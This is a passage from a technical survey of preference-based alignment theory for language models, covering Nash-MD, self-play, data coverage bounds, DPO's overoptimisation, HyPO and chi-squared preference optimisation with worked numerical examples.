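
In the cycle, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30. They approach the equal mixture as β shrinks. The equilibrium's guarantee applies to the penalised score, not the plain win rate. At β = 0.1, C beats the equilibrium mixture 53.8% of the time, slightly more often than it beats the base model. The mixture is still an equilibrium because a policy that always returns C is far from the base model and so has a large penalty.

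### The Nash-MD update

Training the policy against itself, the obvious way to find an equilibrium, can make it cycle. If the policy returns A too often, C wins more, so the update favours C. Too much C then favours B, and too much B favours A. With the usual exponential update and no penalty, each step in this example moves the policy slightly further from the equal mixture.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. Each round has two steps, where η is the step size:

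1. Form a mixture of the current policy and the base model, π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Update the policy towards responses that beat this mixture, π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

They prove that

KL(π_eq ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π_eq ‖ π_t) + 2η².

In each round, the pull towards the base model removes a fraction ηβ of the distance, and the finite step adds at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/β, so the steps have to shrink for it to approach zero. Setting η = 2/(β(t + 2)) in round t gives a distance of at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 nats therefore takes about 800 rounds at β = 1 and about 80,000 at β = 0.1.

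The bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store the earlier ones. Its constant does not depend on the base model's smallest probability. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a result by Lior Shani and colleagues for a similar method that plays against the current policy. That method's convergence speed does depend on the smallest probability, which is a serious drawback for long texts. However, the Nash-MD theorem assumes that the algorithm has access to every exact preference probability and can set each response's probability freely. The version for neural networks samples one response from the current policy and one from a mixture of that policy and the base model, then follows a policy gradient with the preference model's output as the reward.

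### Self-play and the average policy

Older methods for such games train two policies against each other, which is often unstable and doubles the memory needed. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one policy is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical receive the same feedback and stay identical. The paper's method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several responses from the policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each response with the fraction of comparisons it wins.

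The guarantee applies to the average policy, which picks one of the T policies from training at random and returns its response. It assumes a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have outscored the sequence of policies actually played, and no-regret means that regret per round shrinks to zero. Each policy scores one half against itself, so if the total regret is G, no fixed policy averages more than 1/2 + G/T against the sequence. A fixed policy's average against the sequence equals its win rate against the average policy, so no opponent beats the average policy with probability above 1/2 + G/T. For standard algorithms, G grows like √T, so the excess over one half shrinks like 1/√T.

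Under this argument, the last policy could still circle the equilibrium, and storing thousands of language models to average over them is impractical. Swamy and colleagues show, however, that SPO converges to the optimal policy at a fast rate when a hidden reward exists. They tested SPO on continuous control tasks, not language models. When they generated cyclic preferences by pooling groups, SPO consistently found the equilibrium, while the reward-based method always settled on a single deterministic policy.

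### Why covering one good policy is not enough

Fitting general preferences also requires broader coverage from a fixed dataset. When preferences come from a hidden reward, pessimistic methods need the data to cover only the policy one wants to match. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no method can have a guarantee that relies on such limited coverage.

Their construction has four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z. The base model returns W and X half the time each, so the data never include Y or Z. The first three responses all tie with one another. Two sets of preferences are possible:

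| | Z against W | Z against X | Z against Y | A covered equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Tie | Z always wins | Y always wins | Always W |
| Second possibility | Z always wins | Tie | Z always wins | Always X |

In both cases the data cover an equilibrium well, with a coverage coefficient of 2. But each label is equally likely to favor W or X, so we can't tell which equilibrium is the right one, however many labels we collect. A policy that always returns W ties with every response in the first case but loses every time to Z in the second. The best hedge returns X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each, but in either case some response still beats it 62.5% of the time.

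The theorem is a weaker version of this claim. For any method and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of the two problems. The duality gap here is four times the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, so a gap of 1/8 corresponds to an opponent that wins about 53% of the time.

A response's reward doesn't depend on the alternatives, so a cautious reward-based method can ignore responses the data doesn't cover. In a game, a policy's quality depends on the responses it is compared with, and a response outside the data may beat the chosen policy.

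Huang and colleagues also show what is sufficient. Their iterative method fits a preference model to the n comparisons and then improves a policy by self-play, with the same mixed χ² and KL penalty as their direct method. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the duality gap of the resulting average policy is at most

minimum over C of [ missed(C) + C · (V/√m + 1/√n) ].

Here m is the number of additional unlabelled pairs from the base model, and V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The term missed(C) is how much better the best opponent does against the trained policy than the best opponent within a χ² divergence of C from the base model. The data therefore need to cover only a nearly best opponent of the trained policy, not every policy. The four-response construction doesn't meet this requirement, because only Z can beat W and the base model never returns Z. The theorem also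 assumes that the candidate models include the true preferences and the exact solution of each update.

### Win rate as the only evaluation

NLHF makes win rate the goal because it needs no hidden reward. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that comparisons alone justify no other way of evaluating a policy. They impose two conditions on any score for a policy against a given opponent:

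- If the prompt and both responses are fixed, the score must increase with the probability that the policy's response wins.
- If the policy, the opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores.

The first condition makes the score respect preferences. The second makes it respect prevalences, so that each comparison counts as often as it would come up in use. Only one family of scores satisfies both:

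average of h(P(y beats y₀ | x)),

where y comes from the policy, y₀ from the opponent, and h is any increasing function. The proof is short, since every policy is a mixture of policies that return one fixed response. The second condition reduces any score to an average over single comparisons, and the first determines the score of each.

Setting h(q) = q gives the plain win rate. If h(q) is the log-odds of q and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is average reward minus a constant, as in the ΨPO objective of Azar and colleagues. The theorem therefore allows average reward where a reward exists, but it rules out accuracy on held-out comparisons, because that accuracy weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset, even if the policy would almost never give those responses.

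The mixture condition is stronger than it looks. Under it, a policy that alternates between two equally good answers scores the same as one that always gives the first, so variety has no value in itself. The condition also excludes any score that weights a rare disaster by more than its probability. Someone who values variety or wants to give rare disasters extra weight has a reason to reject the condition.

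According to Zhang and Ranganath, the two-stage route and NLHF directly optimise a score of this kind, apart from their KL penalties. DPO does not, although its optimum can be the same. Suppose that in the running example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, judges compare only the second and third responses. A policy with probabilities of 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13 fits those labels perfectly, so its DPO loss is lower than the base model's, but its win rate over the base model is only 42%. Using fresh responses from the current policy does not fully solve this, because the DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts labels, not how often its responses win. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rates instead of the loss to decide when to stop DPO training.

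Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses has a more basic limit. If both responses in each pair come from the base model, the win rate of the resulting policy over the base model is

1/2 + 2 · (variance of the responses' win rates against the base model),

where the variance is over the base model's own responses. In the running example, this gives 55%, compared with 76% for always returning the third response. More data cannot raise it.

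### Learning a target distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) posits an ideal language model π* and asks whether training recovers it, instead of defining a score to maximise. The paper objects that existing theory mostly proves convergence to the optimum of the regularised objective without explaining why that optimum is desirable. The regularisation penalty should matter less as data accumulate, but without it the optimal policy usually returns a single response.

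The paper assumes that judges tend to prefer the responses that the ideal model would give more often:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = π*(y₁ | x)^γ / (π*(y₁ | x)^γ + π*(y₂ | x)^γ).

Three training objectives follow from this assumption:

- Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy directly to the labels. The loss is DPO's without the base-model ratios, and an explicit KL penalty can keep the policy near the base model.
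- Preference distillation first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce the preference probabilities that the reward model predicts.
- Reverse KL minimises KL(π ‖ π*), using the fitted reward divided by γ as an estimate of log π*. This amounts to maximising reward plus the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y | x), which is higher for more varied policies. Adding the usual KL penalty gives a variant of the two-stage objective.

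For all three, the paper proves that KL(π* ‖ π) shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For maximum likelihood without the penalty, the bound is, up to a constant that depends on the range of log-probabilities,

(C / γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that π* is among the candidates, that their log-probabilities stay within a limited range, and that the data measure every candidate's errors on the responses π* would give, which the coefficient C expresses. The rate is 1/n and not 1/√n for much the same reason as in the fast rates for the regularised objective, since KL is also flat at its optimum.

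This theory still uses a Bradley–Terry model, with γ log π* as the reward, so it cannot represent the cycle above. γ also cannot be determined from the labels. In the running example, the ideal policy is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 when γ = 1, and 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 when γ = 0.5, but both predict the same label probabilities. In practice developers choose γ, and therefore how strongly the ideal policy favours the best response. Setting the reward to γ log π* also implies that judges will rarely prefer a long response to a short one, because long responses usually have much lower probabilities.

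### Density ratios without a preference model

Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki introduced in 2025, uses no preference model. Its target is p⁺, the distribution of responses that judges preferred, while p⁻ is the distribution of the others. The method assumes that the base model is a mixture of the two, π_ref = α·p⁺ + (1 − α)·p⁻, with the same α for every prompt. It trains the policy by estimating the ratio p⁻/p⁺. With enough data, the policy converges to p⁺, whatever rule the judges follow.

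DDRO training is unstable in practice. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the density ratio, which has no upper limit where preferred responses are rare. DDRO transforms the loss to control the resulting gradient spikes, but the proof of convergence does not cover the transformed loss.

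Their repair is to estimate p⁺/π_ref instead. Since π_ref contains α·p⁺, this ratio can never exceed 1/α. Let t be a response's log-ratio, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and let φ(t) = log(1 + e^t). The new loss is

average over preferred responses of [(1 + α)·φ(t) − t] + average over the others of (1 − α)·φ(t).

The weight on each response's gradient stays between −1 and 1, so no single response can dominate an update. The loss stops raising a preferred response's probability once that probability reaches 1/α times the base model's. Because of this limit, the method needs no separate KL penalty, and a smaller α lets the policy move further.

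Takahashi and colleagues bound the average of (π(y | x) − p⁺(y | x))² over preferred responses. If the model class contains p⁺, the bound shrinks like 1/√N + 1/√M for N preferred and M other responses. The corresponding bound for DDRO also divides by the square of the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response it can produce, which makes it useless for long texts. The new bound avoids this division, but it only limits differences between probabilities. Nearly all probabilities are tiny for long texts, so a policy could be wrong by a factor of a thousand on most responses and still have a very small error.

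Even a consistent density-ratio method is limited by its target, p⁺, which is also the target of fine-tuning on preferred responses. In the running example, with pairs sampled from the base model and α = 1/2, p⁺ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. A density-ratio method that matched p⁺ exactly would have the same 55% win rate as fine-tuning on preferred responses.

### Pooling people who disagree

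Win rates have their own weakness when judges differ, because a vote shows which response someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss in average utility in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the user's labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with those utilities multiplied by a constant s. A larger s makes the labels less noisy. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over populations, so the best possible distortion is 1.

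Suppose s = 10 and a prompt has a detailed answer and a brief one. For 9% of users, the detailed answer has a utility of 1 and the brief one has a utility of 0. For the other 91%, the brief answer has a utility of 0.02 and the detailed one has a utility of 0. The minority nearly always votes for the detailed answer, and the majority votes for the brief one 55% of the time. Overall, the brief answer wins just over half the comparisons, so a method that follows the pooled votes chooses it, even though the detailed answer's average utility is 0.09, nearly five times the brief answer's 0.018.

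Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 5.0 at s = 10 and 1.3 at s = 2. The pooled labels are consistent with many different populations, and no single policy is good for all of them. Repeated labels from the same people would help, since they would reveal how strong each person's preferences are.

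The bounds differ a great deal between methods, even with unlimited data:

| Method | No limit on KL | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Two-stage training or DPO | Between about s and order s² | At least exponential in s, or unbounded |

The benchmark in the last column is the best policy within the same KL limit. The unbounded case arises when the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently. NLHF's guarantee holds for any base model, KL limit and choice of pairs.

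This is the strongest theoretical argument for NLHF, but the bounds describe worst-case populations, not typical ones. They also assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone, which comparison data cannot confirm. Even a policy with high average utility can serve some groups badly.

### The case for keeping the reward

A reward model is simpler to use than a preference model. It scores 64 responses to a prompt in 64 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. It also turns training into ordinary maximisation, with no opponent that changes with the policy. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, all the scores in their family have the same optimum when there is no penalty, so the general methods have no better target in that case.

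The experiments with language models do not show a clear advantage for NLHF. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used Google's PaLM 2 Large language model as the judge. Six versions of Nash-MD, with different weights on the base model in the mixture, beat the two-stage model between 28% and 60% of the time. Pure self-play beat the two-stage model 49% of the time, and training only against the base model did so 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully and do not claim that theirs is superior.

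Zhang and Ranganath tested the choice of objective more systematically, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and labels from a trained judge. Across 72 combinations of dataset, preference estimate, function h and β, the win rate over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. No choice of h was consistently best, and using the judge's exact probabilities did not reliably help. The drop in each run's loss predicted its win rate better than any of these choices did.

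They also compared how well the two kinds of model predict preferences. On OpenAssistant data, where the original labels come from overall rankings, the reward model was right 82.8% of the time and the pairwise model 80.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the pairwise model was more accurate, at 85.2% compared with 81.4% for the reward model. But its higher accuracy there did not lead to a higher win rate against the starting model. The best policy trained with the pairwise model won 69.9% of the time, and the best one trained with the reward model won 70.5%.

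## What a fixed dataset can guarantee

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can change the loss, β or the length of training, but cannot ask judges about new responses. Training on such data often leads to overoptimisation, in which the fitted reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Huang and colleagues ask whether this happens because the data contain too little information for any algorithm to prevent it, or because existing algorithms use the data poorly.

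Learning from a fixed dataset can fail because the data lack the necessary information or because the algorithm uses the data poorly. Earlier examples show both. With general preferences over W, X, Y and Z, no algorithm could tell from the data which of two equilibria was right. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the comparisons misled the standard method, but a pessimistic method could use them to find the best response. According to the theory, when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, failures come mostly from the algorithm, provided the goal is only to match policies that the data cover.

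### A good fit that leaves a response free

Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which the base model never produces the third. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards, with the prompt's constant set correctly, are too low by 0.05 on each of the first two responses. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.0025. But at β = 0.1, each of these responses has e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 39% goes to the third response. The base model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

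This mistake does not raise the DPO loss, because the ratio between the first two probabilities is exactly right. IPO has the same problem. Unlike earlier constructions of this kind, this one assumes neither that judges always agree, which requires infinite rewards, nor that the fitted rewards are badly wrong.

The result shows that a very bad policy can fit the data well, but it doesn't show that training will find one. A real language model also gives every text some probability, so its KL divergence would be large instead of infinite. Still, a simulation by Song and colleagues suggests that the drift does happen. They gave 500 responses unrelated rewards between −10 and 10 and trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among half of them. The average probability of the other half rose during training, although the data contained no information about their quality.

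Ruling out the construction requires all-policy coverage, which means that for some finite C_all, no policy makes any response more than C_all times as likely as the base model does. Song and colleagues prove that all-policy coverage is also sufficient. If the implicit rewards have mean squared error ε on the base model's responses, DPO's suboptimality gap on the regularised objective is at most a constant times C_all · √ε.

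This condition is less informative for language models than "necessary and sufficient" suggests. C_all is always finite, since every text has some probability, but it is at least 1 divided by the probability of the least likely text. The 200-token response from the first section already puts that lower bound at about 10^60.

### How much bounded rewards help

Two-stage training requires less data coverage than DPO. If the scores lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy is within 2R′/β nats of the base model, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why two-stage training often beats DPO in practice.

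The advantage of local coverage over all-policy coverage can be small. Suppose the rarest response has a base probability of one in a million, R′ = 1 and β = 1. The all-policy coefficient is then 1,000,000. A policy within 2 nats of the base model can still return the rare response about 18% of the time, so the local coefficient is about 180,000, less than a sixfold reduction.

The earlier limit of e^(2R′/β) on the exact optimum's probability ratios is far tighter than this at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it imposes no restriction in this example. The theoretical advantage of two-stage training therefore comes from the bounded scores and disappears as β falls.

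### HyPO

If developers could discard every policy more than 2R′/β nats from the base model before running DPO, Song and colleagues show that it would have the same guarantee as two-stage training. Nobody can do this for a neural network, so their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. DPO already contains the base model's probabilities, but it computes them only for responses in the dataset. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so HyPO has to generate some. Each update has three steps:

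1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of labelled comparisons.
2. Generate two responses to each of a batch of prompts with the current policy, and use their log-ratios to the base model to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence. These responses need no labels.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence. In the summarisation experiment, λ was 0.0001.

The experiment used Pythia models and Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs.

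| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's 6-point lead over DPO with the larger model is much larger than the variation between runs. The lead is less certain with the smaller model, because the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 points for both methods. HyPO took four to five hours to train, while DPO took one to two.

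In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. But Song and colleagues also gave HyPO a penalty for long responses in this experiment, so the result does not isolate the effect of the KL term.

The KL values in the table are also far too large for the theorems to give useful guarantees. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average of a probability ratio, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, so C(π) is always at least e^KL. At 49 nats, that is more than 10^21. The experiment supports the claims that DPO drifts too far from the base model and that a penalty on the policy's own responses helps, but it does not test the bounds.

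### Why KL is a weak brake

Suppose a policy raises one response from a probability of 0.000001 to 0.05 and scales down all the others equally. The KL divergence is

0.05 · log(0.05 / 0.000001) + 0.95 · log(0.95 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.541 − 0.049 = 0.49 nats.

The coverage coefficient is 0.05 × 50,000 plus about 0.9 for the other responses, or roughly 2,500. By this measure, the data provide almost no information about the new policy, yet at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is only 0.049.

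Suppose all responses are equally good, but the fitted reward model overrates a rare one that almost certainly never appeared in a comparison. The table shows how often the optimal policy for this reward model returns that response at β = 0.1, under the usual KL penalty and under the sum of the KL and χ² divergences.

| Reward overestimated by | KL penalty | KL plus χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.0004% |
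| 1.0 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.0013% |
| 2.0 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

Under KL, the response's odds grow exponentially with the error, but adding the χ² term makes the growth roughly linear because that term penalises the ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

### χ² preference optimisation

χ² preference optimisation (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, puts this stronger penalty into a direct loss. It needs one change to DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), χPO uses

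φ(z) = z + log z.

The loss for a comparison is −log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)), where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The theoretical version also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R, 2R], where R is an upper bound on the true reward.

The function φ comes from the general recipe for f-divergences. The mixed divergence χ² + KL corresponds to f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is φ(z) = z + log z. The χ² part supplies the strong penalty, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero, as the recipe requires. Huang and colleagues show that any KL weight above 0 and up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

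The same β imposes a much stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. In the running example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, DPO's target gives the three responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, while χPO's target gives them 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. Developers would therefore normally use a smaller β with χPO.

The first section quoted the guarantee with β already tuned. The full theorem shows what tuning has to balance. Write C for the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and

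s = V · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π| / δ) / n),

where V is the bound on differences between implicit rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO falls short of the comparison policy, on true average reward alone, by at most a constant times

s√C + βC + s²/β.

The theorem assumes realizability and Bradley–Terry labels on pairs of base-model responses. It holds for all comparison policies at once.

Suppose s = 0.01 and C = 4. At β = 0.005, each of the three terms is 0.02, so the total is 0.06. If β is ten times larger, βC rises to 0.2 and the total to 0.222. If β is ten times smaller, s²/β rises to 0.2 and the total is again 0.222. The best β is s/√C, which depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody has identified in advance. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. Setting β = s doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

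### The two errors in the proof

The proof begins with the fact that the trained policy maximises the average of its own implicit reward r̂ minus β times the mixed divergence. On this penalised score, it therefore does at least as well as the comparison policy. If its true reward is lower, the score must undervalue the comparison policy or overvalue the trained one. Huang and colleagues call the first error bias and the second overoptimisation.

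Bias arises because the implicit reward may be too low on the comparison policy's responses, by at most about s√C on average, and because the penalty subtracts up to about βC more.

The χ² penalty limits the overoptimisation error. Let X be the trained policy's χ² divergence from the base model. The implicit reward can be too high by roughly s√X on that policy's responses, but the penalty subtracts βX from the score. Because βX grows faster than s√X, the difference s√X − βX never exceeds s²/(4β), however far the policy moves from the base model. The bound therefore does not depend on the trained policy's own coverage, so the guarantee requires only single-policy coverage.

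This step fails with a KL penalty because the penalty can be much smaller than the possible overestimate of the reward. The policy that returns the rare response 5% of the time has X of about 1,250, so at s = 0.01 its reward could be overestimated by 0.35. With β = 0.005, the χ² penalty deducts 6.25 from that reward, while the KL penalty deducts only 0.0025.

Two-stage training can use the same idea. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that fits an ordinary reward model and then maximises its scores minus a slightly smoothed χ² penalty. Its guarantee no longer depends on V, because developers can clip a reward model's scores directly. The guarantee does include two additional errors, one from using a limited set of unlabelled prompts and one from PPO or another optimiser falling short of the maximum.

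### Four responses and no good β

Huang and colleagues construct an example to show that the problem lies in DPO itself and not only in the proofs about it. The example has four responses and n comparisons, and the class of candidate rewards contains only the true reward and one other.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
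| Decoy | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither the best response nor the decoy. In those datasets the two candidate rewards fit the labels equally well, so fitting may select the rival. No algorithm could find the best response from such data, and the best response's coverage coefficient of 2n reflects this. But the policy that always returns the safe response has a coefficient of only 2, so a good method should be able to match its reward of 1/2.

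Suppose n = 100 and the fit has selected the rival. At β = 0.05, DPO returns the decoy more than 99% of the time, so the policy's true reward is close to zero. At β = 0.22, it returns the safe response 83% of the time and falls short by 0.08. At larger β, more of the probability goes to the base model's filler. For this prompt alone, a β of about 1/log n is a reasonable compromise, and the shortfall then shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

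The complete example therefore adds a second, equally common prompt with the same base probabilities. Its safe response has a small reward of log 2 / (2 log n), and the other three have reward zero. This difference is so small that DPO returns the safe response at most two thirds of the time if β is at least 1/(2 log n). With a smaller β, DPO returns the decoy at least about half the time on the first prompt. No β works for both prompts, so DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n.

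The table gives the average shortfall over both prompts after the unlucky fit, with the best β for each method.

| n | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |

Exact two-stage training with a KL penalty would fail in the same way, because with this reward class it returns the same policy as DPO. Song and colleagues had conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for two-stage training, because the KL penalty is too weak to make it pessimistic, and this example supports their conjecture.

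### Why a supervised loss does not repair DPO

In 2024 Zhihan Liu and colleagues, among others, proposed a simpler repair, which is to add a term that keeps the base model's responses likely:

DPO loss − α · β · (average of log π(y | x) over the base model's responses).

This is the XPO term with its sign reversed, so it encourages caution instead of exploration.

In the four-response example, the extra term does not break the tie for any α. The best response and the decoy have the same base probability, and the policies for the true and rival rewards differ only in which of the two they favour, so both policies have the same average log-probability over the base model's responses.

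The existing proofs for this method avoid the problem by assuming that the class of rewards is convex, so it contains the average of any two candidates. The average of the true and rival rewards gives the safe response, the best response and the decoy 1/2 each. It fits the labels just as well, and the extra term favors it because it predicts a lower reward. At n = 100 and β = 0.05, the resulting policy returns the safe response 98% of the time. But a neural network may not be able to represent such averages, so Huang and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for language models.

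### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to compare the generated summaries with the dataset's reference summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
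| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far less sensitive to poor settings. DPO almost never wins at the smaller β, whereas χPO still wins about half the time. But with one pass at β = 0.05, which is a standard setup for DPO, the two methods are equal within the noise. A team that stops DPO early and chooses β well would have gained little from χPO here.

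The comparison with DPO also favours χPO somewhat. At the same β, χPO has a stronger penalty than DPO, so it should tolerate small values of β better. The probability ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the experiments used a modified φ that raises z to a power, clips it and puts a separate weight on the logarithm. Huang and colleagues tuned the power and the weight for χPO, but DPO has no equivalent settings. A power below 1 gives a weaker penalty than χ². They expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate in that case, but do not write out the proof.

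### Faster rates for a different gap

χPO needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons for a gap of ε. A separate line of work obtains 1/ε from fixed data, also with single-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study the regularised objective with the usual KL penalty. Their main setting has noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but they extend the results to Bradley–Terry labels. Their algorithm has three steps:

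1. Fit a reward function to the data by least squares.
2. Subtract from each response's reward an amount that grows with how poorly the data measure that response.
3. Apply the closed-form solution to the reduced rewards.

The second step makes it very likely that no reward is overestimated. This matters because, when the fitted rewards are never too high, the gap on the regularised objective is at most

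(1/(2β)) · (average squared reward error over the optimal policy's own responses).

The fitted policy gives less probability to responses whose rewards are underestimated, so the largest errors count for less as the policy moves away from the optimum. Errors therefore need to be measured only on the optimal policy's responses. But the fitted policy can give an overestimated response probability that the optimal policy would never give it, as in the table of overrated rewards. The gap between the two policies shrinks like 1/n because the squared errors do.

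The number of samples is of order D² · log N / (βε), up to logarithmic factors, where N measures the size of the reward class. The coefficient D² uses the same ratio of squared disagreements as the earlier two-stage sampling result, but it is an average over the optimal policy's responses instead of the worst case over all responses. If the running example has a fourth response with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 0, and the candidate rewards can take any values, then at β = 1 the worst-case coefficient is 1,000,000 and the average is 4.3.

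A lower bound by Zhao and colleagues shows that, with KL regularization, some dependence on how well the data covers the optimal policy is unavoidable. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise treats single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate for a penalty that averages log(π_ref/π) over the base model's responses instead of the policy's.

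With a χ² penalty, Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient. The gap is at most 1/(2β) times the average squared error over the base model's responses, which are the responses in the data. But the gap is measured on an objective that includes the χ² penalty, so a policy that moves far from the data scores badly even if its reward is high. This makes the best policy on that objective easier to match.

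The fast rates and χPO's guarantee are therefore compatible, because they bound different gaps for different algorithms.

| | χPO | Pessimistic KL method |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Reward alone | Reward minus the KL penalty |
| Policy to match | Any covered policy | The regularised optimum |
| Samples for a gap of ε | Order 1/ε² | Order 1/ε, for fixed β |
| Source of pessimism | χ² term in the loss | Deduction from each fitted reward |
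| Main obstacle in practice | Unstable ratios, choosing β | Computing the deduction for a neural network |

The fast rate does not carry over to a guarantee on reward alone. If a policy is within ε of the regularised optimum, its reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π_c by at most ε + β · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref). To keep the second term as small as the first, β has to shrink in proportion to ε, so a sample size proportional to 1/(βε) becomes proportional to 1/ε².

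Shrinking β also changes which policy the data must cover. In the four-response example, the regularised optimum moves from the safe response to the best one, and its coverage coefficient rises from about 2 towards 2n. χPO's guarantee for matching the safe policy still depends only on that policy's coverage. This guarantee is therefore more useful to a developer who cares about reward and regards the penalty as a safeguard, while the fast rate is more relevant if staying near the base model is part of the goal.

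### Corrupted and private labels

These guarantees assume that every label is a genuine Bradley–Terry judgement. SquareχPO (Xingyu Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that assumption. It keeps χPO's φ but replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. A confident prediction that contradicts a false label can produce a large log loss, but its squared error never exceeds 1.

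The method also works when a privacy mechanism flips some labels at random before anyone sees them. At a common privacy setting, each label stays correct with probability 73%, so a response preferred 88% of the time appears to be preferred 68% of the time. Training can correct for a known flipping rate, but it needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision. False labels from an unknown source are worse because they cause an error that more data cannot remove. If they enter after the privacy step, the correction for the random flips amplifies that error.

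### Testing the bounds

The summarisation experiments show that stronger penalties can prevent some of DPO's failures. Testing whether coverage explains this would require varying coverage while holding everything else fixed. This cannot be done precisely with free text, because the coverage coefficients are extremely large and cannot be estimated from samples. It would be feasible with a fixed set of, say, 1,000 responses per prompt and preference labels drawn from a known reward, because one could then compute every probability, reward and coverage coefficient exactly.

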